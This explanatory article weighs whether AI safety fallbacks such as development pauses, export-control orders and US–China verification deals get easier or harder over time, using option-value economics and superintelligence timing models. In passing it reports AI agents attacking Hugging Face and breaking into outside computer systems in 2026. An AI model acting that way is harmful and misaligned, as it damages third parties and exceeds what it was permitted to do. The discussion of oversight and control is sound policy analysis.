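# AI safety fallbacks that become more feasible as AI advances

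## What a fallback is and what makes it feasible

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. A developer's or government's primary plan is the safety approach it currently follows. In 2026 the primary plan of the leading AI companies is, roughly, to keep building more capable systems while testing each one and improving its safeguards. A fallback is a course of action held in reserve in case the primary plan fails. The best-known fallback is a pause, in which one or more developers or countries stop developing more capable AI systems.

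Holding a fallback in reserve is different from using it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for research on humanity's ability to halt frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), so that this ability can be used if and when enough political will exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also separates the two in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He writes that he would have opposed forcing a slowdown before AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, yet he wants the preparations to start now. Most fallbacks have a lead time, the interval between deciding to build one and being able to use it, so preparation usually has to begin before the fallback is needed.

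A fallback's feasibility is the chance that it would work if someone triggered it on a given date. People disagree about whether that chance rises or falls as AI advances.

The dispute became pressing in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems in several incidents. On 30 November, the AI company Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The same day, its rival OpenAI proposed an adjustable limit on how far superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may exceed human intelligence, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports President Trump's declaration that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, along with a post by Representative Yassamin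 Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development before 2027.

### How AI gets built, and where someone could stop it

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, gives the model its basic abilities, and later stages shape its behaviour. Running the finished model is called inference.

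Training and inference both use compute, computing power mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Much of it belongs to hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres. Joe Carlsmith, a writer who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, thinks compute is an especially promising point of control. The supply chain for the best chips depends on a handful of firms, such as ASML and TSMC, and big data centres are hard to hide.

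Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given performance level halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, an outsider with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years to catch up with a paused leader, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments.

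Verification means checking that a party to an agreement does what it promised. Inspectors can count data centres and examine chips. They have far less to look at when a government quietly pays researchers to improve algorithms on hardware it already owns.

### Four fallbacks

Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint, which a single actor can exercise alone, from collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of their interactions with each other or with an outside authority, such as a regulator.

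Burning a lead is a form of individual restraint in which a developer uses its advantage over competitors to slow down and work on safety without falling behind them. Its attraction is that nobody else has to consent, but the time available is only as long as the lead, and a company that races to build a lead pushes its competitors to race too. Anthropic's delay resembles this fallback on a small scale. It stops pretraining runs for at least six weeks, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees following. Smaller-scale research continues, however, so the delay slows progress much less than a six-week halt to all research would. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it pushes back dangerous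 capabilities by a median of only two to three days. His figure comes from a model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, and he thinks the model understates the effect slightly.

A domestic government order to stop is collective restraint, because it can bind every company in a country at once. The nearest real case is an export control directive that Anthropic received on the afternoon of 12 June 2026. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. Customers had Fable 5 back on 1 July,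 according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The episode is evidence that the US government can get a finished model off the market within hours. It is much weaker evidence that the government can halt development, since the directive covered only access to two models from one company and did not restrict training.

The most ambitious of the four is an agreement between the United States and China in which both would limit AI development and each could verify that the other was complying. Carlsmith thinks the two countries may be in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation holds if each side expects it of the other, rather than the prisoner's dilemma many people picture, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. He illustrates this with invented figures. A country faces a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if its rival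 does, so it has reason to race if the rival is racing. But if the risk is 10 per cent when both go slowly, racing against a slow rival adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and the country may well prefer to stay slow. Carlsmith concedes that a government that does not believe in the risk would race anyway.

So far, the United States and China have taken only modest steps. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes statements from both sides on these measures, and the statements contain no limit on development and nothing to verify.

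The remaining fallback keeps AI systems running but moves AI labour, the research and engineering that these systems do themselves, from making AI more capable to making it safer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a conditional version in which the government sets thresholds for risky automated research. When a company crosses one, incentives shift compute and staff towards safety research, society's defences or spreading the AI that already exists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a much more capable new model may not help to build its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would exempt safety work. A company could adopt such a rule alone (Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait), or a law could impose it on all companies. The weak point is the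 line between safety and capability work, because research meant to make AI safe can also lead to breakthroughs in capability.

### Five ingredients of feasibility

It helps to split feasibility into what a fallback needs in order to work:

- Technical means: the tools to do the thing, such as a way to detect a hidden training run or to tell safety research from capabilities research.
- Legal authority or access: a statute that lets an agency halt training, a treaty that lets inspectors in, or simply a company's control over its own machines.
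- Political will: the people who hold that authority have to want to use it, and to keep wanting to when the costs arrive.
- Leverage over those who refuse: fines and court orders at home, and abroad chip supply, sanctions or, at the extreme, the threat of attacks on data centres.
- Enough time to carry the measure out before the danger that it is meant to prevent.

A fallback needs all five together, so its feasibility is at most the chance of having the least likely one. Suppose that by 2029 there is a 90 per cent chance of good verification tools and a 10 per cent chance that the US and Chinese governments both want a treaty. The treaty's feasibility is then at most 10 per cent, and even better tools would hardly raise it. The June directive had everything its narrow purpose required, and it worked quickly because Anthropic could turn off its own servers, the Commerce Department had a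 power it was ready to use, and Anthropic obeyed. An order to stop all frontier training would require much more political will, and probably much more legal authority.

The ingredients can also move in opposite directions. If the US and China signed an agreement three years from now, the technical means would probably be better than if they signed the same agreement today, since AI labour could help to design the monitoring of chips and data centres. But leverage would probably be worse. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, the compute needed for any fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 23 in three years, or roughly 6 to 150 at the ends of their interval. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, it would take about 4,400 by then at the central estimate. Inspectors would have to look for far fewer chips, and many more governments and companies would own enough hardware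 to defy the agreement.

That estimate is two years old, and the rate may have changed. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. But IFP notes that, as of August, independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup in capability growth.

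### Would it work, is it needed, is it worth it?

People tend to confuse whether a fallback is feasible with whether it is necessary and whether it is worthwhile. A fallback might be unnecessary, even if it would work perfectly, because the primary plan is going well. It could also be needed but have no chance of working. Even if a fallback is workable and necessary to remove some risk, its drawbacks might outweigh the benefit of removing that risk.

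A sentence in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) shows how easily the question of whether a pause is feasible gets mixed up with whether it is needed and what it would sacrifice. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes safe AI is possible. His belief in safe AI bears on whether a pause is needed, and the benefits bear on what it would sacrifice. The worry about authoritarian states is a good reason to doubt a pause by democracies alone, but it doesn't settle whether a pause would hold if China had joined and inspectors could check it. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible. That is close to a conditional pause, a commitment to pause when a stated capability or danger sign appears, and it makes sense only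 if one company can feasibly stop, whether or not the whole industry can.

Lifland disagrees with him mostly about how much slowdown is needed. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so using up the lead cannot be enough and an international deal is probably required. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

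Carlsmith's concerns about restraint carry weight because he favours it. He worries that an international regime strong enough to work could concentrate power dangerously, that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian rivals, and that a long delay leaves the world exposed to other catastrophes that safe superintelligence might have prevented. He also points out that a fallback with a low chance of success can still be worth pursuing, depending on how far effort can raise that chance and what the same effort would achieve elsewhere.

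### Two rival claims about time

One argument that options close is that algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute a dangerous system needs, so controlling chips becomes less effective each year. Another is that AI systems that do AI research shorten the time between a warning and the danger, while treaties and inspectorates take as long to set up as before. On this view, a closing window eventually shuts, meaning that the option becomes unusable or much less effective. A now-or-never argument is that the option should be used at once because it will soon be unavailable.

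The claim that some options become more feasible assumes that actors and tools will change. Carlsmith notes that new technologies and productivity from AI labour may change the available interventions in important ways. He also expects political will to shift as evidence of danger builds up and AI affects more lives. On this view, people who call a fallback hopeless today are judging it by current tools and politics.

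Carlsmith's remark is more cautious than the claim it supports. He says that the options may change, so some could get worse, and he calls AI labour "a source of variance". Restraint depends on decisions by people and institutions, so he thinks it is plausibly harder to speed up with automated work than technical research is. Amodei's September essay goes further. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, whereas researchers can learn much more from current models. If he is right, a year of delay would improve safety more now than it would have then. That would make a slowdown more valuable, but it could still become harder to bring about.

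Both claims can hold at once for different fallbacks, or for different ingredients of the same one. A government that waits for better verification tools gains option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It also faces a hazard rate, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes or the option is permanently lost. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the size of each, and these will differ between a company with a few months' lead and two governments that have not yet begun to negotiate limits.

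## When waiting is worth it: the mathematics of acting now or later

Economists studying wilderness, canals and polluted lakes worked out how to weigh the benefits of keeping a choice open against the dangers of delay, long before anyone asked the question about AI. Like a pause in AI development, these cases involve a decision that is hard to reverse, made under uncertainty that may shrink with time.

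### Learning before an irreversible choice

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that planners could develop now or later. Development is permanent, but waiting keeps both choices open. If the planners expect to learn more about what the land is worth, they should count the chance to use that knowledge as a benefit of waiting. This benefit is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The economist Claude Henry made a similar argument in the same year.

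*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the idea in a two-period model. Development brings a known return in the first period. In the second, it brings a gain with probability p or a loss with probability 1 − p, and the planners learn which before making their second decision. If development looks worthwhile on average, planners who ignored this information would develop the land in the second period anyway and sometimes suffer the loss. Using the information avoids that loss, so the quasi-option value is the size of the loss multiplied by 1 − p.

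Waiting isn't always right, even though quasi-option value is never negative. In this model, planners should develop the land immediately if the first-period return is larger than the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann point out that Arrow and Fisher never claimed otherwise.

The model also assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, where people learn only by developing. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the land they grow on. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, though how much depends on how quickly further development stops yielding new information.

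Both kinds of learning occur in AI. Amodei argues that researchers can learn far more about the dangers from current models than they could from the models of 2023. That is a claim about dependent learning, since someone had to build the current models first. But if researchers can learn most of the remaining lessons by studying existing models, halting work on more capable ones would sacrifice little knowledge.

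### Why the benefits may need to be twice the costs

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) examines how far the benefits of an irreversible project must exceed its costs before it is worth starting. It begins with a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. Digging the canal would do permanent damage, but if the government waits, it can still dig later. Because the canal can be dug only once, digging now is justified only if it is better than digging at any later date.

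McDonald and Siegel assume that the value of a project fluctuates at random. Someone who waits can profit if the value rises and decline to invest if it falls. In one of their cases, the value has no expected growth, the interest rate is 2 per cent, and the yearly variance of the value's growth rate is 0.02 (a standard deviation of about 14 per cent). The investor should then wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), also reports that such a high bar is reasonable.

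But options can vanish. While an inventor waits to launch a product, a competitor may release something that makes it worthless. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant chance of losing the option has the same effect as a higher interest rate. With a hazard rate of 0.1 a year in their formula, the investor in the 2 per cent case should go ahead once the benefits exceed the cost by a third. With a hazard rate of 0.6, 14 per cent is enough.

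Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the general theory in their 1994 textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how their option value relates to quasi-option value. Dixit and Pindyck's concept is broader because it includes every advantage of being able to wait, such as paying later, whereas quasi-option value includes only the advantage of learning.

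### When both acting and waiting are hard to undo

Postponing a canal does the Everglades no harm, but while a pause is postponed, AI development continues, perhaps to the point of disaster. Pollution policy also involves reasons both to wait and to act early, which Pindyck (2001) analyses in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. Power companies that install scrubbers to satisfy a new rule cannot get their money back, which is a reason for a government to wait before imposing the rule. But some ecosystems never recover from pollution, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck calls avoiding this permanent damage a "sunk benefit". He also notes that adopting a policy is "rarely a now or never proposition".

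In his numerical example, 300,000 tons of a pollutant enter the environment each year, and each accumulated ton does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, the government will learn whether the annual damage from then on is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely. Ending the emissions costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. The government does better to wait ten years and act only if the damage is $30 a ton, even though acting immediately passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, with benefits exceeding the cost by $0.5 billion. Compared with acting immediately, waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and adds an expected $1.243 billion in damage, a net gain of $87 million.

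Small changes reverse this result. If the pollutant decays at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the government can cancel the policy after ten years and recover 90 per cent of its cost.

More uncertainty, by contrast, favors waiting. If the future damage is either nothing or $40 a ton, with the same average as before, waiting is better by $506 million, even though the worst case is now worse. In the worst case, the government would adopt the policy whether or not it had waited. Waiting helps when the damage turns out to be low, because the government avoids spending money on the policy, and the damage in that case is now lower than before.

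Uncertainty about AI does not always favour waiting. In Pindyck's example, a government that waits ten years suffers extra pollution, but its policy then cuts emissions as well as it would have at the start. No disaster can strike before then and make the policy useless. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes a model by Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher that does include a random, permanent catastrophe, which becomes more likely as pollution rises. Pindyck considers the catastrophe's effect very limited, since it only raises the effective discount rate. That may be fair for a small yearly risk, but the investor's case shows that it is not fair for a hazard rate of 0.1 or 0.6.

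Reversing a policy takes political effort as well as money. Pindyck thinks governments find it hard both to adopt a new policy and to change one already in place. The economist Charles Sims notes that the irreversibility of policy often has a larger effect than the irreversibility of environmental damage. AI fallbacks probably vary a lot in how hard they are to reverse. Anthropic can end its six-week delay whenever it likes, but governments would struggle to dismantle an international inspectorate or to rebuild one they had closed.

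### How much weakening can a fallback afford?

Waiting becomes less attractive if the fallback gets weaker in the meantime. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason to expect this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they do, whole industries depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This pattern, known as Collingridge's dilemma, is common, but some fallbacks may escape it if AI makes them easier to carry out.

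A small example shows how much weakening would be too much. Its numbers are made up and are not real-world estimates.

Suppose there is a probability q = 0.3 that continued AI development is dangerous. A pause costs C = 10, and a disaster that nobody stops costs L = 100. If a government pauses now, the pause works with probability p₀. If the government waits, it learns for certain whether the danger is real and pauses only if it is. By then, the pause works with probability p₁. The expected costs are:

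- Pause now: C + q(1 − p₀)L
- Wait and learn: q[C + (1 − p₁)L]

Pausing now therefore costs more than waiting by C(1 − q) − qL(p₀ − p₁). The first part, C(1 − q), is the expected saving from not pausing when there was no danger. The rest is the extra expected damage from relying on a weaker pause. Waiting is better as long as

p₀ − p₁ < C(1 − q)/(qL).

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 7/30, so waiting is better unless the pause's chance of working falls by more than about 23 percentage points.

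If a pause would work with probability 0.6 today, pausing now has an expected loss of 22, compared with 30 for never pausing. Waiting has an expected loss of 18 if that probability falls to 0.5 in the meantime, but 24 if it falls to 0.3, in which case the government should have paused at the start.

The case where feasibility falls to 0.5 also illustrates quasi-option value. A government that waited but learned nothing would do best to pause later anyway, at an expected cost of 25. Learning reduces this to 18, so the quasi-option value is 7, which equals the C(1 − q) in the formula. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this quantity from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Here the value of information is only 4, because a government that could never learn would pause at once, at an expected cost of 22.

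Waiting is much harder to justify when the disaster is larger. If L is 1,000 instead of 100, the tolerable fall shrinks to 2.3 percentage points. Two people who agree about everything else in the example could still disagree about waiting because one is thinking of ordinary economic damage and the other of human extinction.

If the pause becomes more feasible with time, the formula favours waiting however large L is, provided that no disaster strikes before the government learns whether the danger is real. Suppose instead that half of all real dangers would strike without a usable warning, and that in the other half a later pause would work with probability 0.6, the same as a pause now. The expected loss from waiting is then 22.5, slightly more than the 22 from pausing now, so the lack of warning is enough by itself to cancel the benefit of learning.

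Reversibility also changes the calculation, as it did in Pindyck's example. If the government can lift the pause once it learns there is no danger, and so avoid half the cost, the tolerable fall in feasibility halves to about 12 points. If it can avoid 90 per cent of the cost, the tolerable fall is only 2.3 points.

### How long to wait for a fallback that is improving

The first example has only one later date, so it doesn't show how long to wait. A second example, also with made-up numbers, concerns a government that will certainly need a fallback and wants the best chance of success. The fallback improves each year, but each year also brings a chance of disaster or of losing the fallback for good.

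Let the chance of success if the government triggers the fallback after t years be

p(t) = 1 − (1 − p₀)e^(−gt).

Here p₀ is the chance of success today, and g is the rate at which the gap between p(t) and 1 closes. The government gets through t years of waiting with probability e^(−ht), where h is the hazard rate. Its overall chance of success is e^(−ht) × p(t).

Waiting a moment longer improves the fallback at the rate g(1 − p). It also loses chances of success at the rate hp, since a disaster wastes a fallback that would have worked with probability p. The government should trigger the fallback when the two are equal, which happens when

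p = g/(g + h).

Solving for time gives a wait of (1/g) × ln[(1 − p₀)(g + h)/h] years. If p₀ is at least g/(g + h), the government should act at once.

Take p₀ = 0.2 and g = 0.3, so that the fallback has a 20 per cent chance of working today, 41 per cent in a year and 56 per cent in two years. The best wait depends heavily on the hazard rate:

| Hazard rate h | Chance of disaster or loss within a year | Best wait | Feasibility when triggered | Overall chance of success |
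|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.9 years | 75% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 1.6 years | 50% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 7 months | 33% | 23% |
| 1.2 or more | 70% or more | None | 20% | 20% |

With a hazard rate of 0.1, waiting the optimal 3.9 years raises the chance of success from 20 to 51 per cent. With a rate of 0.6, the optimal wait adds only three percentage points. A government that mistook a rate of 0.6 for 0.1 and waited 3.9 years would have a 7 per cent chance of success, compared with 20 per cent if it had acted at once.

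Nobody knows h. If 0.1 and 0.6 are equally likely, the best wait is about two years, with a 31 per cent chance of success. If h were known to be 0.35, the average of the two, the best wait would be 1.3 years. Uncertainty makes the best wait longer because two years without disaster are some evidence that the hazard is low.

The example also treats g and h as unrelated, but the same AI progress could raise both. More capable systems might design better ways to monitor data centres and also be more dangerous. If both rates double, the best wait halves from 3.9 to 1.9 years, and the overall chance of success stays at 51 per cent. Faster progress would then do no harm as long as the government could prepare and decide twice as fast, which would be hard for a legislature. If h grows faster than g, the chance of success falls.

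The calculation also leaves out the possibility of trying more than once. Suppose h is 0.1 and the government tries now, with a 20 per cent chance of success, then tries again after 3.9 years if it fails. If the failure does no lasting damage, the overall chance of success is 61 per cent, compared with 51 per cent if the government waits and tries only once. But a failed pause might discredit the idea, or companies might learn from it how to evade the next one. The early attempt is not worthwhile if failure would cut the later chance of success by about a quarter or more.

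The formula for p(t) is also optimistic, because it lets feasibility rise to 100 per cent. If a lack of political will capped feasibility at 50 per cent, the best wait with h = 0.1 would be 2.9 years, and the overall chance of success would fall from 51 to 28 per cent.

### The same rule for deploying superintelligence

A simple model from 2021 applies the same mathematics to when humanity should deploy a superintelligent system. It assumes that an aligned system, one with goals compatible with human survival and flourishing, secures an excellent future, and that an unaligned one causes extinction. Waiting gives researchers time to improve the odds of alignment, but it also leaves humanity exposed to other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that an aligned superintelligence could help counter. The best time to deploy is when the proportional rate of improvement in the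 chance of success has fallen to the background rate of extinction. This rule also holds in the second example, because g(1 − p)/p equals h at the best moment.

If the risk from deployment falls by 10 per cent a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity should wait until the deployment risk is about 1 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that would take around 30 years. Nick Bostrom's later timing model also weighs the gains from safety work against the losses from delay.

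In the 2021 model, waiting means holding back superintelligence, and the hazard comes from everything else. In the second example, a government that waits is letting AI development continue, so AI is a major part of the hazard. The same equation can therefore give an optimal wait of decades before deploying superintelligence but only months before pausing AI development, and a long optimal wait in one model doesn't support delay in the other.

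The 2021 model also shows how governments could reach different answers. A government mostly worried about its own destruction would use a higher hazard rate than humanity as a whole. If it put that rate at 1 per cent a year, it would deploy at a risk of about 9 per cent, although the right level for humanity was about 1 per cent. Sharing a safety technique could then increase the danger. For example, if the technique cut the deployment risk from 12 to 8 per cent, the government might deploy a system it would otherwise have held back.

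### Paying to prepare

Pindyck notes in his 1998 paper that governments can often start with policies of limited scope. In one version of the pollution problem in his 2001 paper, the government chooses how much to cut emissions, and each further cut costs more than the last. Waiting is better by $68 million if eliminating the first ton costs $4,000, but acting now is better by $76 million if it costs $1,000.

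Tewari (2026) separates preparation from action in a model of firms adopting AI, presented in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*. A firm can install an AI system now, which earns money immediately but locks in technology that may soon be out of date. It can also wait to see how good AI becomes, or pay for a pilot, a limited trial that earns nothing at first but builds skills that would make a later installation more profitable. After piloting or waiting, the firm can still decide not to install anything.

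A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the value it is expected to add to the later decision, discounted for time, exceeds what it costs. In one of Tewari's examples, the firm expects AI to become 1.8 times as good, but a system installed today would capture only 20 per cent of the improvement. On his scale, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014 and installing now would lose 0.098. If the installed system could capture 80 per cent, installing now would be the best choice, worth 0.358. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and he chose these values to illustrate the model.

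A government can prepare for a pause in much the same way, by drafting legislation, training inspectors and testing ways to monitor chips. In the first example, preparation is worthwhile if it costs less than qL times the amount by which it raises p₁. With q = 0.3 and L = 100, raising the later chance of success by ten percentage points is worth up to 3. With L = 1,000, it is worth up to 30, three times the cost of the pause.

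Preparation can even be better than both other choices. In the earlier case, the pause would work with probability 0.6 now and 0.3 later, so pausing at once cost 22 and waiting cost 24. If the government spends 1 on preparation and this keeps the later probability at 0.45, the total expected cost is 20.5.

In the second example, preparation increases g. If it doubles g from 0.3 to 0.6 while h remains 0.1, the best wait falls to 2.9 years and the overall chance of success rises from 51 to 64 per cent. But if feasibility grows only because someone works on it, g is zero for a government that does nothing, and waiting just uses up time.

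Tewari emphasises that a pilot is worth only what the firm can carry over to the later decision. A polished demonstration tied to one AI model may teach a firm very little. Inspectors who can monitor only today's chips might be of no use in five years, while a law that lets inspectors into data centres would probably stay useful for longer. His model leaves out strategic competition, which is a serious gap for a pause because developers who see a government preparing one might hurry to finish their training runs first.

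### When waiting is just carrying on

Companies and governments often describe waiting as keeping their options open. For this to be true, they need to be willing and able to use the option later. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, examine how firms fail at this. (A real option is a choice about a practical investment that works like a financial option.)

An investor who holds an option to buy shares can check the share price at any time, can do nothing to improve the company, and has to decide by a fixed date. Adner and Levinthal call this "wait and see". Managers of a research project "act and see", because what they learn depends on what they do, and they can change the project's goals as they go. They usually have no fixed deadline.

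It is also very hard to show that such a project has failed. If researchers miss a target, this proves only that they didn't reach it with the time and money they had. The managers can always say that another year or a different approach would work, and their incentives differ from those of the executives who decide whether to end the project. So a firm may intend to stop if the results are bad, and then never stop. Adner and Levinthal think that to avoid this, a firm has to fix the project's scope and the conditions for abandoning it in advance.

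An AI company that continues development while it learns whether a pause is necessary is in much the same position as these managers. It runs many of the tests, and when a model fails one it can change the training and try again. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible. This is a weak trigger, because no number of failed attempts to make AI safe could prove that the next attempt would fail too. A better trigger would be a specific test result by a specific date, with someone outside the company judging whether it had met the requirement.

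Adner and Levinthal acknowledge that strict conditions may lead a firm to abandon a project just as it has discovered something valuable that nobody was looking for. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), they argue that this is a strategic trade-off and accuse their critics of treating it as a simple problem of implementation. A fixed trigger for an AI pause could similarly stop harmless work, or miss a danger that nobody foresaw when writing it.

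The same problem arises when deciding whether to end a pause. Even tests that can reveal dangers cannot prove that a system is safe in every situation, so people who want the pause to continue can always ask for another year of research. If a government agrees in advance what evidence would end a pause, the pause is less likely to become permanent by default. This also strengthens the case for pausing early, because it reduces the expected harm from an unnecessary pause.

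## Pausing later, with more capable AI to help

The benefit of a pause depends on how much safety research gets done during it. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers too scarce and too slow for the job. If AI systems could do much of this research, each month of a pause would reduce the danger more than it would today. A pause could then become more valuable over time, even if no easier to bring about.

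One advocate of pausing later has tentatively guessed that an international pause would do plausibly ten times as much good once AI could help significantly with the research. If so, ten weeks of pause at that stage would be worth about two years now. A later pause would then do more good in expectation unless it were less than a tenth as likely to work as a pause today, assuming no disaster struck first. The advocate still thinks that being about to start an international pause would be better than the current situation.

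Alignment research would still take time if AI sped it up. Carlsmith stresses that even if AI systems did all of the work, the result would depend on how long they had to do it.

### Comparing a launch with no launch

The models in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) mostly favour a short pause at a late stage. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. It makes sense to wait for a safer operation, but about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligent system might learn to cure.

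His first model offers only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

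(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 per cent. It rises again if life also gets better: when each year after the launch is worth twice as much as a year now, the thresholds are 98.6 and 66.7 per cent.

These thresholds compare launching only with never launching. Even if launching at a 90 per cent risk is better than never launching, waiting might be better still, because a few years of safety work might bring the risk down to 20 per cent.

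### How long to hold back

The next model allows for waiting. Before the launch, existing people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5 per cent a year, which matches their 40 remaining years. After a successful launch the rate, m₁, is about 0.07 per cent. Safety work lowers the risk of a disastrous launch at a continuous rate r. Existing people gain the most expected years of life if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

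p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already below this level, launching immediately is best for them. This applies the general timing rule, with ordinary deaths as the hazard.

If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19 per cent. The best wait is then eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is only about 3 per cent, but the risk falls from 50 per cent to that level in 3.9 years. If it removes 1 per cent a year, waiting reduces the risk so slowly that the best choice is to launch immediately, even at a 50 per cent risk.

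Long waits therefore make sense only when the risk is very high and safety improves slowly but steadily. (One of these entries looks like a mistake. For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 14.3 years, while his formula gives about 31.)

He then varies his assumptions about what people value. In the case where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, because distant centuries of life then matter less. It falls to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good. It rises again to 8.4 years if people are also somewhat risk-averse about how long they live, at a level he takes from health economics research. The launch then has a 20.6 per cent risk of killing everyone.

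### Before and after AGI arrives

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom distinguishes two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers could first deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and researchers can study only weaker systems during it. In Phase 2, developers have AGI but deliberately pause before deploying it widely, so researchers can test the AGI itself and perhaps use it for safety work.

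He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, followed by diminishing returns, and splits the phase into four:

- Phase 2a lasts 0.3 years, or 3.6 months, with risk falling at a rate of 70 per cent a year. Researchers shape the actual system, look for failures and raise its capabilities slowly.
- Phase 2b lasts one year, at 25 per cent. The easiest problems are gone, but advanced AI tools still help.
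- Phase 2c lasts five years, at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the scenario. This is no faster than progress before AGI.
- Phase 2d has no end. Risk falls by 2 per cent a year as researchers do fundamental work or develop new kinds of system.

During the 1.3 years of Phases 2a and 2b, the remaining risk falls by 48 per cent. At the pre-AGI rate of 5 per cent a year, the same reduction would take almost 13 years. In this scenario, a late pause therefore reduces risk about ten times as fast as an early one, which is close to the tenfold guess. At a pre-AGI rate of 10 per cent, it is about five times as fast. But Bostrom assumes this advantage in building the model, so the model is not independent evidence for it.

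The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best length of pause after AGI arrives. These are some of the results, for different risks of killing everyone if the launch happened today:

| Time until AGI | Yearly safety progress before AGI | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable (5% in Phase 2c) | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
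| 5 years | 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 5 years | 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 years | 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | 10% | No pause | No pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

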